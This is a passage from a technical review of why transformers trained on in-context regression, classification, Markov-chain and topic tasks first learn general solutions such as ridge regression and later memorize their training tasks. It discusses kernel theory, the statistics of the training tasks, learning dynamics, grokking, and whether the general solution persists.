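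$$t^\top \mu + \tfrac{1}{2}\, t^\top \Sigma\, t .$$

This is quadratic in $t$, so its third and higher derivatives are zero. A Gaussian is the only distribution whose third and higher cumulants are all zero.

A finite set of tasks drawn from a Gaussian is not Gaussian. For example, the two one-dimensional tasks 1 and −1 have mean 0 and variance 1, like the standard Gaussian, but their average of $w^4$ is 1 instead of 3. The fourth cumulant of a mean-zero distribution is the average of $w^4$ minus three times the squared variance, so it is −2 for the two tasks and 0 for the Gaussian. The higher cumulants of a random set of $M$ tasks shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{M}$ as $M$ grows.

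Turnbull and Simon also prove that replacing the $M$ tasks in the dMMSE formula with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance gives exactly ridge regression with that mean and covariance as its prior. dMMSE therefore differs from ordinary ridge because it depends on the higher cumulants of the training tasks, and because the mean and covariance of those tasks differ slightly from the 0 and identity that ordinary ridge assumes.

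The second difference is large when there are few tasks. When $M \le D$, the covariance is zero in some directions, and in those directions the predictor always returns the average training task. The transition in linear attention thus corresponds to a condition on the covariance in the kernel theory.

### How close the degree-three solution comes to ridge

Averaged over inputs and noise, the sum of $y_i x_i$ is $L$ times the task vector. If the training tasks have mean zero, the degree-three solution therefore recovers on average a fraction

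$$\frac{L}{L+D+1}$$

of a new task. This is the earlier factor for linear attention with $s = 1$ and no noise. For 8 dimensions and 16 examples it is $16/25 = 0.64$. It approaches 1 slowly, and reaching 0.9 takes 81 examples.

At this context length, the degree-three solution is a poor approximation to ridge. With a noise variance of 0.25, its average squared error on a new task, not counting the noise in the target, is about 2.9. Predicting zero gives an error of 8, and ridge gives less than 0.3. The terms of degree five include one that improves generalization, and it recovers a further fraction

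$$\frac{(D+1)\,L}{(L+D+1)(L+D+3)},$$

which is 0.21 in this example and brings the total to 0.85. A kernel machine benefits fully from this term only if the training tasks have no skewness, because otherwise it learns a memorizing term of the same degree first.

Real transformers come closer to ridge than this. In Panwar and colleagues' run with 256 tasks, for example, the transformer agreed with ridge at every context length when its out-of-distribution loss was lowest. Such a transformer must have learned many high-degree terms that depend only on the mean and covariance of the tasks before it learned the memorizing terms of degree five and seven. The kernel theory derives a different order. Turnbull and Simon conjecture that feature-learning networks often learn the helpful degree-five term early when the tasks have little skewness. For transformers, the theory therefore works best as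 a claim that they learn the mean and covariance of the tasks before the higher cumulants. The exact relation between dMMSE and ridge supports this claim at any context length, but it concerns only the two formulas and does not show that training follows this order.

### Tests with fixed features

Memorization in kernel regression takes too many contexts to observe directly. With 16 tasks in 5 dimensions, Turnbull and Simon measured the error on up to 50,000 contexts and found it close to the theory. To show the later rise in error on new tasks, they had to extend the theoretical curve to $10^{12}$ contexts.

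Turnbull and Simon therefore used random-features networks, in which only the second of two layers learns. These approximate kernel regression but can train on far more data. They trained one on 8 tasks in 4 dimensions, with 5 examples per context and about 3.4 billion contexts in total. Its error on new tasks fell below that of dMMSE between $10^5$ and $10^6$ contexts, as it learned the degree-three term. The error was lowest when the network had fully learned that term, and rose again from about $10^7$ contexts as it learned the degree-five term. They measured the network's overlap with each term separately, so the experiment tests the proposed cause as well as the shape of the curve.

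This is transient ridge in a network that learns no features. However, Turnbull and Simon tailored the features to the task by making the underlying kernel linear in $x_q$ and removing the terms they knew had zero coefficients. They expect standard kernels to behave the same way with enough data. The experiment shows that a network need not learn features if suitable ones are already present, but it does not show that generic fixed features would work at a practical scale.

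Another test used only 4 training tasks in 3 dimensions, with a mean of exactly zero and a covariance equal to the identity. Four such vectors form the corners of a regular tetrahedron. With 96 examples per context, the recovery factor is 0.96. The network began to generalize at about $10^6$ contexts and came close to ridge regression on new tasks. It did not memorize during a run of nearly $10^9$ contexts, although in the theory it eventually would. So a few tasks can be enough for the network to generalize if they cover all directions equally.

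The result is less informative about the role of higher cumulants, because a tetrahedron is far from Gaussian. If its corners are $(1,1,1)$, $(1,-1,-1)$, $(-1,1,-1)$ and $(-1,-1,1)$, the product of the three coordinates is 1 at every corner, but its average under a Gaussian is 0. So the memorizing terms exist, but the network has not learned them. In the theory, their coefficients shrink as $1/L$, so they are small with a context of 96 examples. With that many examples, dMMSE and ridge also make similar predictions on the training tasks, so memorizing helps little.

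In their version of the threshold experiment, Turnbull and Simon saved computing time by stopping each run once the random-features network was close to the best degree-three solution. They estimate that learning the degree-five terms would have taken at least a hundred times as much data. The networks had therefore not begun to memorize individual tasks at any $M$. More tasks mainly improved the mean and covariance that the degree-three term uses. This experiment is closer to the transition in linear attention than to the transformer threshold.

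### Changing the statistics of 256 tasks

The theory predicts that if memorization in transformers depends on the higher cumulants, reducing them should delay memorization even when the number of tasks $M$ stays the same. Turnbull and Simon tested this prediction with three sets of 256 tasks. They trained each transformer for 300,000 steps with batches of 64 sequences, at a constant learning rate and without weight decay.

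They adjusted every set of tasks to have a mean of exactly zero and identity covariance. One set was otherwise a random draw. The other two consisted of 128 vectors and their negatives, which makes all odd cumulants zero. They then optimized the vectors in these two sets until the fourth cumulant had the desired size. The table gives the size of each cumulant as the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

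| Set of tasks | Third cumulant | Fourth cumulant | Course of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | About 1.6 | 5.2 to 5.7 | Approaches ridge, then begins to memorize |
| Symmetric, fourth cumulant reduced to 30% | 0 | 2.39 | Stays near ridge for longer |
| Symmetric, fourth cumulant removed | 0 | At most 0.002 | Stays near ridge to the end of the run |

This is the best evidence that the theory applies beyond kernels, because it comes from an intervention on standard transformers. The comparison between the two symmetric sets is the clearest, because the random draw also has a third cumulant, and the delay relative to the random draw could therefore come from removing either statistic.

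The procedure also kept the sixth cumulant small in both symmetric sets. In the last set, the fourth cumulant was almost zero as well, and symmetry made the third, fifth and seventh zero. The absence of memorization in that set therefore does not show that the fourth cumulant alone drives memorization, but the difference between the two symmetric sets shows that the fourth cumulant has a large effect on when memorization occurs.

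Turnbull and Simon conclude that generalization depends on how Gaussian the training tasks are, not on how many there are. The experiment supports the first half of this claim, but the number of tasks still limits how Gaussian a set can be. In 8 dimensions, the fourth cumulant has 330 independent entries and the sixth has 1,716. A symmetric set of 256 tasks has only 1,024 adjustable coordinates, because it consists of 128 vectors and their negatives. These counts suggest that such a set can match a Gaussian up to the fourth order but not, in general, up to the sixth.

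### Underfitting or competing solutions

If ridge is only an underfitted dMMSE, that explains why a model trained on a finite set of tasks should arrive at ridge rather than another imperfect solution. The best predictor based on only the mean and covariance of the training tasks is ridge, so the model can reach it without any bias toward the Gaussian that generated the tasks.

Turnbull and Simon contrast this with explanations in which a memorizing circuit and a general circuit compete. (A circuit is a part of the network that carries out one computation.) They count the loss-and-complexity account of Carroll and colleagues among these explanations. In Turnbull and Simon's random-features networks, transient ridge occurs without such competition. Only the second layer of these networks learns, so the training loss is a quadratic function of that layer's weights and has no separate basins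 for two solutions.

That does not show that transformers work the same way. The two accounts are also partly compatible. A network that has learned only the mean and covariance may well have a lower LLC than one that has also learned the higher-order terms. If so, the kernel theory would explain why ridge is the simpler solution. The accounts differ on whether the transformer extends one solution or replaces it with another.

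Yan and colleagues found that one transformer can retrieve familiar tasks and still infer unfamiliar ones, which favours separate mechanisms. A model that had fully implemented dMMSE would return a mixture of training tasks for every context and would have no general method for unfamiliar tasks. The experiment with 256 tasks challenges the competition accounts, which would have to explain why the fourth cumulant changes the loss or complexity of dMMSE enough to delay memorization. Turnbull and Simon found only slight differences in loss, but they did not measure the LLC.

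The task-diversity threshold fits the underfitting account only loosely. Above the threshold, more data moves transformers closer to ridge. If more data always adds further terms of dMMSE, these transformers must still be improving the terms based on mean and covariance. This is possible, but the theory gives no value of $M$ at which it should happen.

### What the kernel theory leaves out

The theory covers linear regression with Gaussian inputs. Its method for finding the eigenfunctions relies on approximations that Turnbull and Simon have not proved in general. They tested the method numerically for four kernels in four dimensions and found good agreement. The error formulas fail in one dimension, where the data violate an assumption behind them.

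The theory has a more serious gap at short contexts. It covers only the prediction made after the last example, and its simplest results hold when there are many more examples than dimensions. Transformers learn to predict at every position, and much of the benefit of memorizing tasks comes in short contexts, where the theory's approximations are least accurate.

The theory also cannot predict the critical time of a transformer. The two-layer transformer of Carroll and colleagues, trained on 16 tasks in 8 dimensions, begins to depart from ridge regression after about 2.6 million sequences. The random-features network needed about 10 million, even though its problem was easier, with 8 tasks in 4 dimensions, and its features were specially chosen. Transformers learn features that make the higher-order terms easier to fit, and the theory does not describe how quickly this happens.

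The advantage of learned features can be much larger when the tasks are nonlinear. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) studies targets that are a nonlinear function of $w^\top x$ and compares two one-layer attention models. One applies fixed nonlinear features before attention, and the other applies attention to the raw inputs and then learns a nonlinear function of the result. The model with fixed features needs a context of order $D^k$ examples to recover a component of degree $k$, while the other needs order $D$ examples to recover all components together. In $D = 8$ dimensions, a component of degree three therefore requires 512 examples with fixed features and 8 with learned ones, up to constant factors. The model with fixed features can still reach a lower error on its training tasks when those tasks are few and there is enough training data.

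## The same shift and its reverse in other tasks

In linear regression, changing the number of tasks $M$ changes the loss gap between dMMSE and ridge, the time a transformer needs to memorize the tasks, and the capacity it needs to store them, so regression experiments alone can't easily show which of these matters. Other problems help separate these factors. In some, both solutions can fit the training data perfectly. In others, researchers have sped up or slowed down one solution and observed the effect on the other.

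### In-context learning that fades in classification

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found a similar rise and fall in image classification. Its standard data set has 1,600 classes of handwritten characters with 20 images each. Each sequence contains eight labelled images and an unlabelled query image, and a 12-layer transformer must predict the query's label. Three of the labelled images come from the query's class. Every class keeps its label throughout training, so the transformer can either copy the label of a matching image in the context or recall the label from its weights.

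The test for copying randomly assigns the labels 0 and 1 to two classes in each sequence, so recall is useless. The test for recall leaves the query's class out of the context. Copying improves early in training and then fades over tens of millions of steps, while recall slowly improves and the training loss keeps falling. An earlier study with the same settings stopped at 500,000 steps, before copying reached its peak.

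The number of classes has a similar effect to $M$ in regression. With more classes, copying reaches a higher peak and fades more slowly, even when the data set is the same size. Singh and colleagues showed this by comparing 12,800 classes of 20 images with 1,600 classes of 160 images, a total of 256,000 images in each case.

The explanation based on loss is harder to apply here. A transformer switches from ridge to dMMSE because dMMSE has a lower training loss, but copying and recall can both classify every training sequence correctly. Singh and colleagues suggest that a small difference in loss remains. Attention always gives some weight to images that don't match, so copying is never quite exact, and more confident answers lower the training loss even when all of them are already right. They left testing this idea for later work.

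### Shared parts and competition

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, looked inside a smaller transformer, with two attention layers and no MLPs. Its sequences have two labelled images and a query, and there are 12,800 classes. ("Coopetition" means cooperating and competing at the same time.)

The strategy that replaces copying combines memory with context. The transformer has memorized which label belongs to the query, but it can output that label only if the label appears somewhere in the context, attached to any image. If the label is absent, accuracy is barely above chance. This strategy resembles dMMSE, which also uses the context to choose among stored answers.

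The early and late strategies share the second layer, which finds a label in the context and copies it to the output. Only the first layer changes much. Early on, its attention heads pass information from each image to the label that follows, so that the second layer can find the label whose image matches the query. Later, each position attends to itself instead. To check that the second layer's role stays the same, the researchers replaced the second half of the network at each checkpoint with the second half from the end of training. At checkpoints after the initial plateau, this hardly changed the network's behaviour.

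This sharing helps copying appear. When the researchers reshuffled the labels in every training sequence, so that only copying worked, a new transformer stayed on a plateau for a long time. It learned quickly when given the second layer of a transformer that had finished an ordinary run. A second layer from a run in which copying had never been useful also helped, but only if taken after roughly 10 to 32 million sequences. The strategies also compete, since a transformer that had fully learned the late strategy no longer developed copying on ordinary data.

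Researchers disagree about whether training extends one solution or replaces it with another. Neither view fits this transformer exactly, because training keeps one part of its early strategy and replaces the other.

A small mathematical model reproduces the rise and fall. It learns four vectors $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ by gradient descent on the loss

$$\Big( \lVert a^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - a \otimes b \otimes c \rVert^2 + \mu \Big)\, \lVert d^* \otimes b^* \otimes c^* - d \otimes b \otimes c \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert a \otimes d \rVert^2 ,$$

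where the starred vectors are the correct values and $\otimes$ forms all products of the vectors' entries. Copying needs $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the late strategy needs $d$, $b$ and $c$, so they share two parts. The last term penalizes having both $a$ and $d$. The late strategy is slower to learn because $d$ has 160 entries and the other vectors have 20 each. The constant $\mu$ stands for an error that copying cannot remove. If $\mu$ is positive, copying appears first and later disappears. If $\mu$ is zero, copying is as good as the late strategy and stays.

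Singh and colleagues then looked for a change to the data that would bring $\mu$ close to zero. Normally the matching image in the context is a different drawing of the query's character. When they used the query image itself instead, copying persisted in the two-layer transformer. The same change stopped copying from declining in the 12-layer transformers of the 2023 experiments, although copying had not yet faded completely in the comparison run.

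This intervention is good evidence that copying fades because it is slightly less accurate. It isn't conclusive, because identical images also make matching easier to learn, which could change how quickly the model learns each strategy. There is no equivalent test for regression at finite $M$, since dMMSE is by definition the best predictor for the training tasks.

### A race between copying and memorizing

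A low loss explains why a model eventually settles on a solution, but the general solution must also form before memorization makes it unnecessary. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) derived when this happens. Their training set contains $M$ items, each with one of two labels. Each sequence shows $L = 100$ labelled items and then repeats one of them without its label. A transformer with one attention layer and an MLP memorizes the labels when $M$ is well below 10,000 and copies them from the context when $M$ is well above that.

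The theory assumes that the MLP memorizes, the attention layer copies, and the network adds their outputs. Two numbers describe the attention layer: $\beta$ is how strongly the query attends to a matching item, and $w$ is how much the copied label counts. While both are small, and leaving out a minor term, gradient descent gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c}{L}\, e^{\beta}, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c}{L}\, w\, e^{\beta},$$

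where $c$ is the average probability that the MLP gives to the wrong label. It starts at 1/2 and falls towards zero as the MLP memorizes. Because $c$ multiplies both equations, memorization slows the attention layer down. The two parts therefore compete even though the network simply adds their outputs.

Suppose first that the MLP memorizes nothing, so that $c$ stays at 1/2. Dividing the first equation by the second gives $dw/d\beta = 1/w$, so $w = \sqrt{2(\beta - \beta_0)}$ if $w$ starts at zero and $\beta$ at $\beta_0$. Putting this into the second equation and integrating gives the time at which copying forms:

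$$t_{\text{copy}} \approx \int_{\beta_0}^{\infty} \frac{2L\, e^{-\beta}}{\sqrt{2(\beta - \beta_0)}}\, d\beta = L\sqrt{2\pi}\, e^{-\beta_0}.$$

If the MLP does memorize, progress towards copying depends on the accumulated value of $2c$. When the MLP can learn all the labels, this total stays finite no matter how long training lasts, and it acts as a memorization time. The network learns to copy only if this time is longer than $t_{\text{copy}}$.

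In separate experiments on the MLP, the memorization time grew as $M^{0.7}$. Since $t_{\text{copy}}$ is proportional to the context length $L$, the threshold should grow as $L^{1/0.7}$, or about $L^{1.43}$. Nguyen and Reddy measured an exponent of 1.41 in trained transformers, so doubling the context length multiplies the threshold by about 2.7. Their measurements also indicate that the MLP can memorize as many as 50,000 items, so limited storage does not explain the threshold.

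In the formula, $t_{\text{copy}}$ also depends exponentially on the initial value $\beta_0$, so random initialization should determine the outcome near the threshold. In about 250 runs near 10,000 items, transformers either learned to copy fairly early or did not learn it within 450,000 steps. By contrast, the regression transformers that Carroll and colleagues trained on 182 and 256 tasks ended up between ridge and dMMSE.

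The theory explains less well why copying fades. Once the network copies well, little loss remains, and memorization becomes extremely slow. Copying then fades only if weight decay acts more strongly on the attention layer than on the MLP. As memorization advances, the copied label becomes less useful, and weight decay shrinks $w$.

In Singh and colleagues' 2023 experiments, however, copying faded without any regularization, and weight decay on the whole network made it last. Weight decay on the MLPs or the image encoder also helped, but weight decay on the attention layers alone did not. Nguyen and Reddy suggest that the effects of a common penalty on different parts of a larger network are hard to separate. In regression, the two-layer transformer also moved away from ridge without weight decay, but there dMMSE's lower loss gives a reason for the shift.

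### Two thresholds for Markov chains

In Nguyen and Reddy's theory, a network below the threshold memorizes without generalizing first, so the general solution appears during training only above the threshold. The task-diversity threshold in regression is different, because it is the level above which ridge remains at the end of training. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, by Gibson, Cui and Reddy, measures both kinds of threshold in one problem.

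The sequences come from $M$ Markov chains with 10 states each, and a two-layer transformer predicts the next state. The general solution estimates transition probabilities by counting transitions in the current sequence. The memorizing solution identifies which training chain produced the sequence and retrieves that chain's probabilities. Before learning either, the transformer uses a cruder general rule based only on how often each state occurs.

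| Number of chains | Course of training after the crude rule |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Memorizes the chains |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Counts moves, then memorizes the chains |
| Above about 7,000 | Counts moves and continues to do so |

The middle range corresponds to transient ridge. In the two-layer regression transformer, that range runs from about 16 to 256 tasks.

Two interventions show that learning speed sets the lower threshold. Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the general solution by reducing the gradient for the attention pattern it needs, without changing what the network can compute. The threshold roughly doubled. They then sped up memorization by giving the second MLP the identity of the chain that had produced the sequence, and the threshold rose about tenfold. Like Nguyen and Reddy, they found that runs close to the threshold either learned the general solution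 or missed it, with few cases in between.

The evidence about the upper threshold is less direct. Gibson and colleagues measured how long the transformer takes, after it first generalizes, to reach a training loss below that of the general predictor. This delay grows with $M$ roughly as

$$\frac{1}{(M_{\text{upper}} - M)^2},$$

and the fit puts $M_{\text{upper}}$ at about 7,000. A separate extrapolation, from the share of chains that the transformer memorizes, gives about 5,000. Both figures depend on extrapolation, and above the threshold the training loss still falls slowly, which matters for whether ridge lasts at high $M$.

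Gibson and colleagues think limited capacity probably causes the upper threshold. To support this, they built a reduced network that contains only the memorizing mechanism. It encodes each pair of neighbouring states, averages the codes into one summary vector, and decodes this vector into a prediction. Removing one hidden layer from the decoder lowered the threshold tenfold, while adding one to the encoder hardly changed it. The threshold grew roughly exponentially with the width of the summary vector, up to about 100 entries.

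They also found the summary vector in the full transformer. When they replaced the vector from one chain's sequence with the vector from another's, the transformer predicted as if the sequence came from the other chain. The general solution instead uses the second attention layer to find earlier occurrences of the current state and read what followed them. Both solutions use the first layer to look at the previous state. The solutions in the two-layer classifier also share one layer, but it is the second.

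The mechanism alone does not determine whether a network memorizes. The reduced network memorized small sets of chains, but with many chains and a wide enough summary vector, it learned the general rule using the same parts.

### How much data each solution needs

Cagnetta and Christensen asked how much data any learner would need for each solution, rather than how quickly it is learned, which depends on the network and the optimizer. They studied documents drawn from $M$ topics, the same problem as the urn task that Wurgaft and colleagues modelled. Each topic is a fixed set of probabilities for the $V$ words of a vocabulary. The training set contains $n$ documents of $T$ words, and all the words in a document come from one topic.

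The specialized predictor, which plays the part of dMMSE, has to know the $M$ topics. Each topic has $V-1$ free probabilities, because they must add up to 1. Estimating these from $m$ words costs an extra loss of about $(V-1)/(2m)$ per prediction. If the learner can tell which documents share a topic, it has about $nT/M$ words for each, so the extra loss is

$$\frac{M(V-1)}{2nT}.$$

Cagnetta and Christensen also prove this result, in the limit of many documents, for a Bayesian learner that has to infer the topics. Specialization therefore requires the number of training words, $nT$, to exceed $MV$.

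The general predictor is the urn task's rule of adding one to every count. Apart from the final conversion to probabilities, this is a linear map from $V$ word counts to $V$ outputs. A learner that has to estimate the map from data must fit about $V^2$ numbers, whatever the number of topics, at an extra loss of about $V^2/(2nT)$. Let $G$ be the reduction in loss that the rule achieves compared with treating all words as equally likely. Learning the rule pays off once its cost is below $G$, which means

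$$nT > \frac{V^2}{2G}.$$

This condition does not depend on $M$, so more topics delay specialization but not the general solution. The general solution comes first if $M$ is much larger than $V/(2G)$.

For a vocabulary of 32 words and documents of 128 words, $G$ is about 0.23, and the two scales are as follows.

| Topics ($M$) | Documents for the general rule | Documents for specialization |
|---|---|---|
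| 16 | 17 | 4 |
| 512 | 17 | 128 |
| 4,096 | 17 | 1,024 |

With 16 topics, the model has enough data to specialize before the general rule becomes worthwhile, but with 4,096 topics, only the general rule is worthwhile over a wide range of data amounts.

Transformers with a single block (one attention layer and one MLP) follow both scales. Cagnetta and Christensen trained them with different vocabularies, numbers of topics, document lengths and corpus sizes. When they plotted the loss on training topics against $nT/(MV)$, the curves coincided and declined at the predicted rate. The loss on new topics began to fall at a point that depended on $V^2/G$ but not on $M$, and rose again near $nT = MV$.

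Cagnetta and Christensen's theoretical estimate for the general rule assumes, without proof, that a transformer learns by fitting the linear map. Their experiments compare separate networks trained on corpora of different sizes, so the horizontal axis shows the amount of data, not the time within one run. They leave the course of a single run to future work. They still conclude that a growing corpus must eventually end the general phase unless something constrains the model, which is relevant to whether ridge lasts at high $M$.

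The same kind of count does not predict when regression transformers depart from ridge regression. A set of 256 tasks in 8 dimensions is only 2,048 numbers, yet the two-layer transformer began to depart from ridge after about 30 million sequences. How the networks use their data probably explains much of the difference. The topic transformers trained repeatedly on a fixed corpus until more training no longer helped, so the information in the corpus was the limit. The regression transformers trained on each sequence once, and with gradient descent they probably learned the tasks much more slowly than the data allowed.

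Cagnetta and Christensen object to calling the specialized predictor "memorizing" because it stores the $M$ topics rather than the $n$ documents, and it predicts new documents from those topics well. They regard this as a kind of generalization within the training distribution. The same is true of dMMSE, which stores the training task vectors and works on new sequences from those tasks. The objection matters for comparisons with grokking, where a network does memorize individual training examples.

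### Grokking and solutions of equal loss

In the standard grokking experiment, a network learns addition modulo a prime $p$ from a fixed subset of the $p^2$ possible sums. It soon answers all the training sums correctly but fails on the others. After much more training, its accuracy on the remaining sums rises abruptly. Singh and colleagues described fading in-context learning, where the general solution comes first, as the opposite of grokking.

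The trade-off between loss and complexity cannot by itself explain why memorization comes first in grokking. In transient ridge, the later solution has a lower loss, and this advantage grows in proportion to the number of samples $n$. In grokking, both solutions fit the training data almost perfectly. With no loss gap, the log-odds in favour of the simpler solution are approximately

$$\Delta\lambda \log n ,$$

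where $\Delta\lambda$ is now the amount by which the memorizing solution's LLC exceeds that of the general one. The log-odds never change sign, so an ideal Bayesian learner would prefer the general solution throughout and would show no delay. The training set also stays the same size during grokking, so $n$ cannot stand for training time.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) therefore separates two questions that the account of transient ridge combines. The LLC determines which of several solutions with nearly equal loss the posterior prefers, but the timing of the move from one solution to another during training depends on the optimizer. On this view, a network memorizes first because gradient descent reaches the memorizing solution sooner, and then drifts towards a simpler one.

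In 100 runs with $p = 53$, the estimated LLC of a two-layer network rose to a peak during grokking, then fell while accuracy on the training sums stayed the same and accuracy on the other sums increased. The estimate uses only the training data, so it is not just another measure of test performance. The fall is consistent with a move to a simpler solution, whereas the LLC of some regression transformers rises when they begin to move away from ridge regression.

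Their exact formulas give less support to this picture. For a network with $H$ hidden units, the LLC is at most $pH/2$ for the memorizing solution and $H(3p-1)/2$ for a typical late solution. With $p = 53$ and $H = 1{,}024$, these are about 27,000 and 81,000, so the late solution would be more complex. It could be simpler only if it used fewer than about a third of the hidden units. Cullen and colleagues allow for solutions that use fewer units, but they also found that the final LLC keeps growing with the network's width. The two formulas are also not fully comparable, because the one for memorization assumes that the first layer stays frozen.

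*Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) derives a much lower learning coefficient for the general solution, but it approximates the coefficient by counting active components and says this approximation may be loose. The measured fall in the LLC is therefore better evidence than either calculation.

Neither calculation gives the length of the delay. Lakkapragada's finding that free energy explains little of the variation in grokking times fits the view that the timing depends on the optimizer. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports that the delay varies as the strength of regularization to the power −0.64 and as the amount of data to the power −2.04. Doubling the regularization cuts the delay by about a third, and doubling the data cuts it by about three quarters. Between memorization and generalization, the overall size of the weights falls to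 a median of 42% of its earlier value.

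## Whether the general solution lasts

Most of the theories imply that at every finite $M$, a transformer with enough data and capacity eventually moves away from ridge. The LLC account, the three-parameter formula and the kernel theory all predict that it ends at dMMSE, and Cagnetta and Christensen reach the same conclusion for a growing corpus of topics. Yet in the regression experiments, transformers approach ridge when the number of training tasks is above the threshold, and they are still close to it when training stops.

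The dispute is whether these transformers are stable at ridge or are leaving it too slowly to see in any run so far. Wurgaft and colleagues note that their switching time tends to infinity as the loss gap between the two predictors shrinks to zero. At finite $M$ the gap stays above zero, but the switching time may still exceed any practical run.

### Extended training above the threshold

The main evidence for stability comes from Raventós and colleagues, whose small model kept the same threshold when they trained it for 2 million steps instead of 500,000. The $M^{0.47}$ fit for the turning point also stopped holding above $2^{10}$ tasks. If it had held, a transformer with $2^{15}$ tasks would have turned away from ridge after only about five times as many steps as one with $2^{10}$ ($32^{0.47} \approx 5.1$).

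If the turning point grows as $M^p$, a run $r$ times as long gives transformers with $r^{1/p}$ times as many tasks the time to turn, so the measured threshold should rise by the same factor. For a fourfold longer run, the factor is 19 if $p = 0.47$, 4 if $p = 1$, 2 if $p = 2$ and 1.3 if $p = 5$. The experiment located the threshold to within a factor of two, so a fixed threshold probably rules out growth up to about $M^2$, but the experiment could have missed anything much steeper.

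The learning rate summed over all steps is four times as large in the 2-million-step run as in the 500,000-step run, so the longer run gives the transformer more opportunity to change. But the learning rate falls during training, and the last 500,000 steps of the longer run contribute only about 7% of its sum, so a departure from the general solution that began in those steps would hardly show.

### Gradual movement towards dMMSE

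Wurgaft and colleagues found signs of slow memorization in transformers that still generalize. In the urn problem, the relative distance keeps shifting towards the memorizing predictor even at high task diversity. In 8-dimensional regression with 256 or 512 tasks, the transformer gets closer to ridge over 100,000 steps but approaches dMMSE faster. They present this as refuting the claim that more training above the threshold only brings a transformer closer to ridge.

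A transformer can approach both predictors at once if its predictions do not lie exactly between them. Write the predictions as

$$f = \text{ridge} + p\,(\text{dMMSE} - \text{ridge}) + e ,$$

where the remaining error $e$ is uncorrelated with the difference between the predictors. Let $G$ be the mean square of that difference and $E$ the mean square of $e$. The squared distances are then

$$d(f, \text{ridge}) = p^2 G + E, \qquad d(f, \text{dMMSE}) = (1-p)^2 G + E .$$

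With squared distances, $E$ cancels in the formula for the relative distance, so the relative distance equals $p$ exactly. If $G = 1$ and $p$ rises from 0.1 to 0.2 while $E$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the squared distance from ridge falls from 0.51 to 0.14, even though the transformer has moved towards memorization.

A positive $p$ means that the transformer has stored information about its particular training tasks. Averaged over random draws of the task set, training sequences have the same distribution as sequences from new tasks. Ridge regression gives the conditional mean under this distribution, so its error is uncorrelated with anything a network can compute from the context alone. A predictor with no information about the specific tasks therefore has $p = 0$, apart from chance variation in the draw.

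Much of the disagreement is thus about what to measure. Raventós and colleagues located the threshold by the distance from ridge, which combines $p$ with the remaining error $E$. Their learning-rate schedule may also have hidden a rise in $p$. Lowering the learning rate reduces random fluctuations in the weights, which probably reduces $E$, so the distance from ridge could fall late in a run even while $p$ rises.

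The regression evidence is weaker than the word "refutation" suggests. Raventós and colleagues found that their small model, which has the same embedding size, turns away from ridge at 256 and 512 tasks, so movement towards dMMSE would be expected at these values. Wurgaft and colleagues count their own transformers as above the threshold because they still generalize after 100,000 steps, but those steps use only a tenth of the data in a standard run of the base model. The noise and context length also differ between the experiments, so the thresholds need not agree. Wurgaft and colleagues think that the distance from ridge would eventually start to rise at every $M$ they examined, but they are extrapolating from the trend in the relative distance.

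A rising $p$ can also level off, as it did in many of their runs at a constant learning rate. They offer a rough analogy with Gibbs sampling, which draws random samples and is more likely to reach the best solution if its temperature falls slowly. By this analogy, a falling learning rate should help a transformer reach dMMSE, but the worry about the 2-million-step runs was that it would hold the transformer back. Both can be true, because a slow decline may help the weights settle, while a rate close to zero stops them from moving. Some schedules that helped in a shorter run still led to a plateau when training ran longer.

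### Four explanations for persistence

Carroll and colleagues consider four reasons why transformers above the threshold might stay at ridge, but reach no firm conclusion. The transformers may lack the capacity for dMMSE, need more training, have lost the ability to change, or follow rules that differ from those of the Bayesian posterior.

Capacity matters because dMMSE can replace ridge only if the network can approximate dMMSE well enough to get a lower loss than ridge. Larger networks had higher thresholds in most of the experiments on model size, which supports this explanation.

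However, the two-layer transformer would have to run out of capacity at roughly 256 to 362 tasks. A set of 362 tasks contains only 2,896 numbers, and the network has 2.65 million weights. The narrowest versions that Carroll and colleagues trained have about a sixteenth as many weights, yet their thresholds are only slightly lower. Raventós and colleagues' small model has roughly 200,000 weights in its layers and still moved away from ridge regression when trained on 1,024 tasks. Storage is therefore unlikely to limit the two-layer transformer, though having only two layers may restrict what it can compute with the stored tasks.

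Turnbull and Simon's experiment with sets of 256 tasks also shows that a transformer can stay near ridge regression without running out of storage. Changing the statistics of the tasks delayed memorization, even though the number of task vectors to store stayed the same.

A transformer without the capacity to memorize every task might still differ slightly from ridge. It could store some of the tasks and treat the rest as draws from the Gaussian, which would give a lower training loss than ridge. It would then have a small positive $p$, so the slow drift in the relative distance could be partial memorization that never goes further.

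A transformer that appears to have settled on the general solution may still leave it if trained much longer. The best evidence comes from the urn problem, where Wurgaft and colleagues' transformers with 256 and 512 urns left the general solution only in runs of 20 and 100 times the standard length. In regression, the two-layer transformers with 182 and 256 tasks were also still improving slowly on their training tasks when training stopped.

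Carroll and colleagues object that the critical times near the threshold come well before the end of training. With 256 tasks, the critical time is step 29,700 of 150,000, double that for 128 tasks. At that rate of growth, it would be about 59,000 steps for 512 tasks and 119,000 for 1,024. Both transformers should therefore turn away from ridge regression before training ends, but neither visibly does.

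This objection is less decisive than it looks, because the critical time marks only the start of a departure that, with 256 tasks, was still unfinished when training ended. With more tasks, the departure could begin during the run and be too slow to see. The recorded critical times give a faint hint of this:

| Training tasks ($M$) | Lowest out-of-distribution loss (step) |
|---|---|
| 362 | 28,300 |
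| 512 | 34,400 |
| 724 | 39,900 |
| 1,024 | 145,300 |
| $\infty$ | 150,000 |

The first three transformers reach their lowest loss on new tasks early. If they were still improving, their loss should be lowest near the end of training, as it is when training tasks are unlimited. The early minima could mean that these transformers later get very slightly worse on new tasks. They could also be a shared fluctuation, since all the runs start from the same weights and use the same 512 test sequences.

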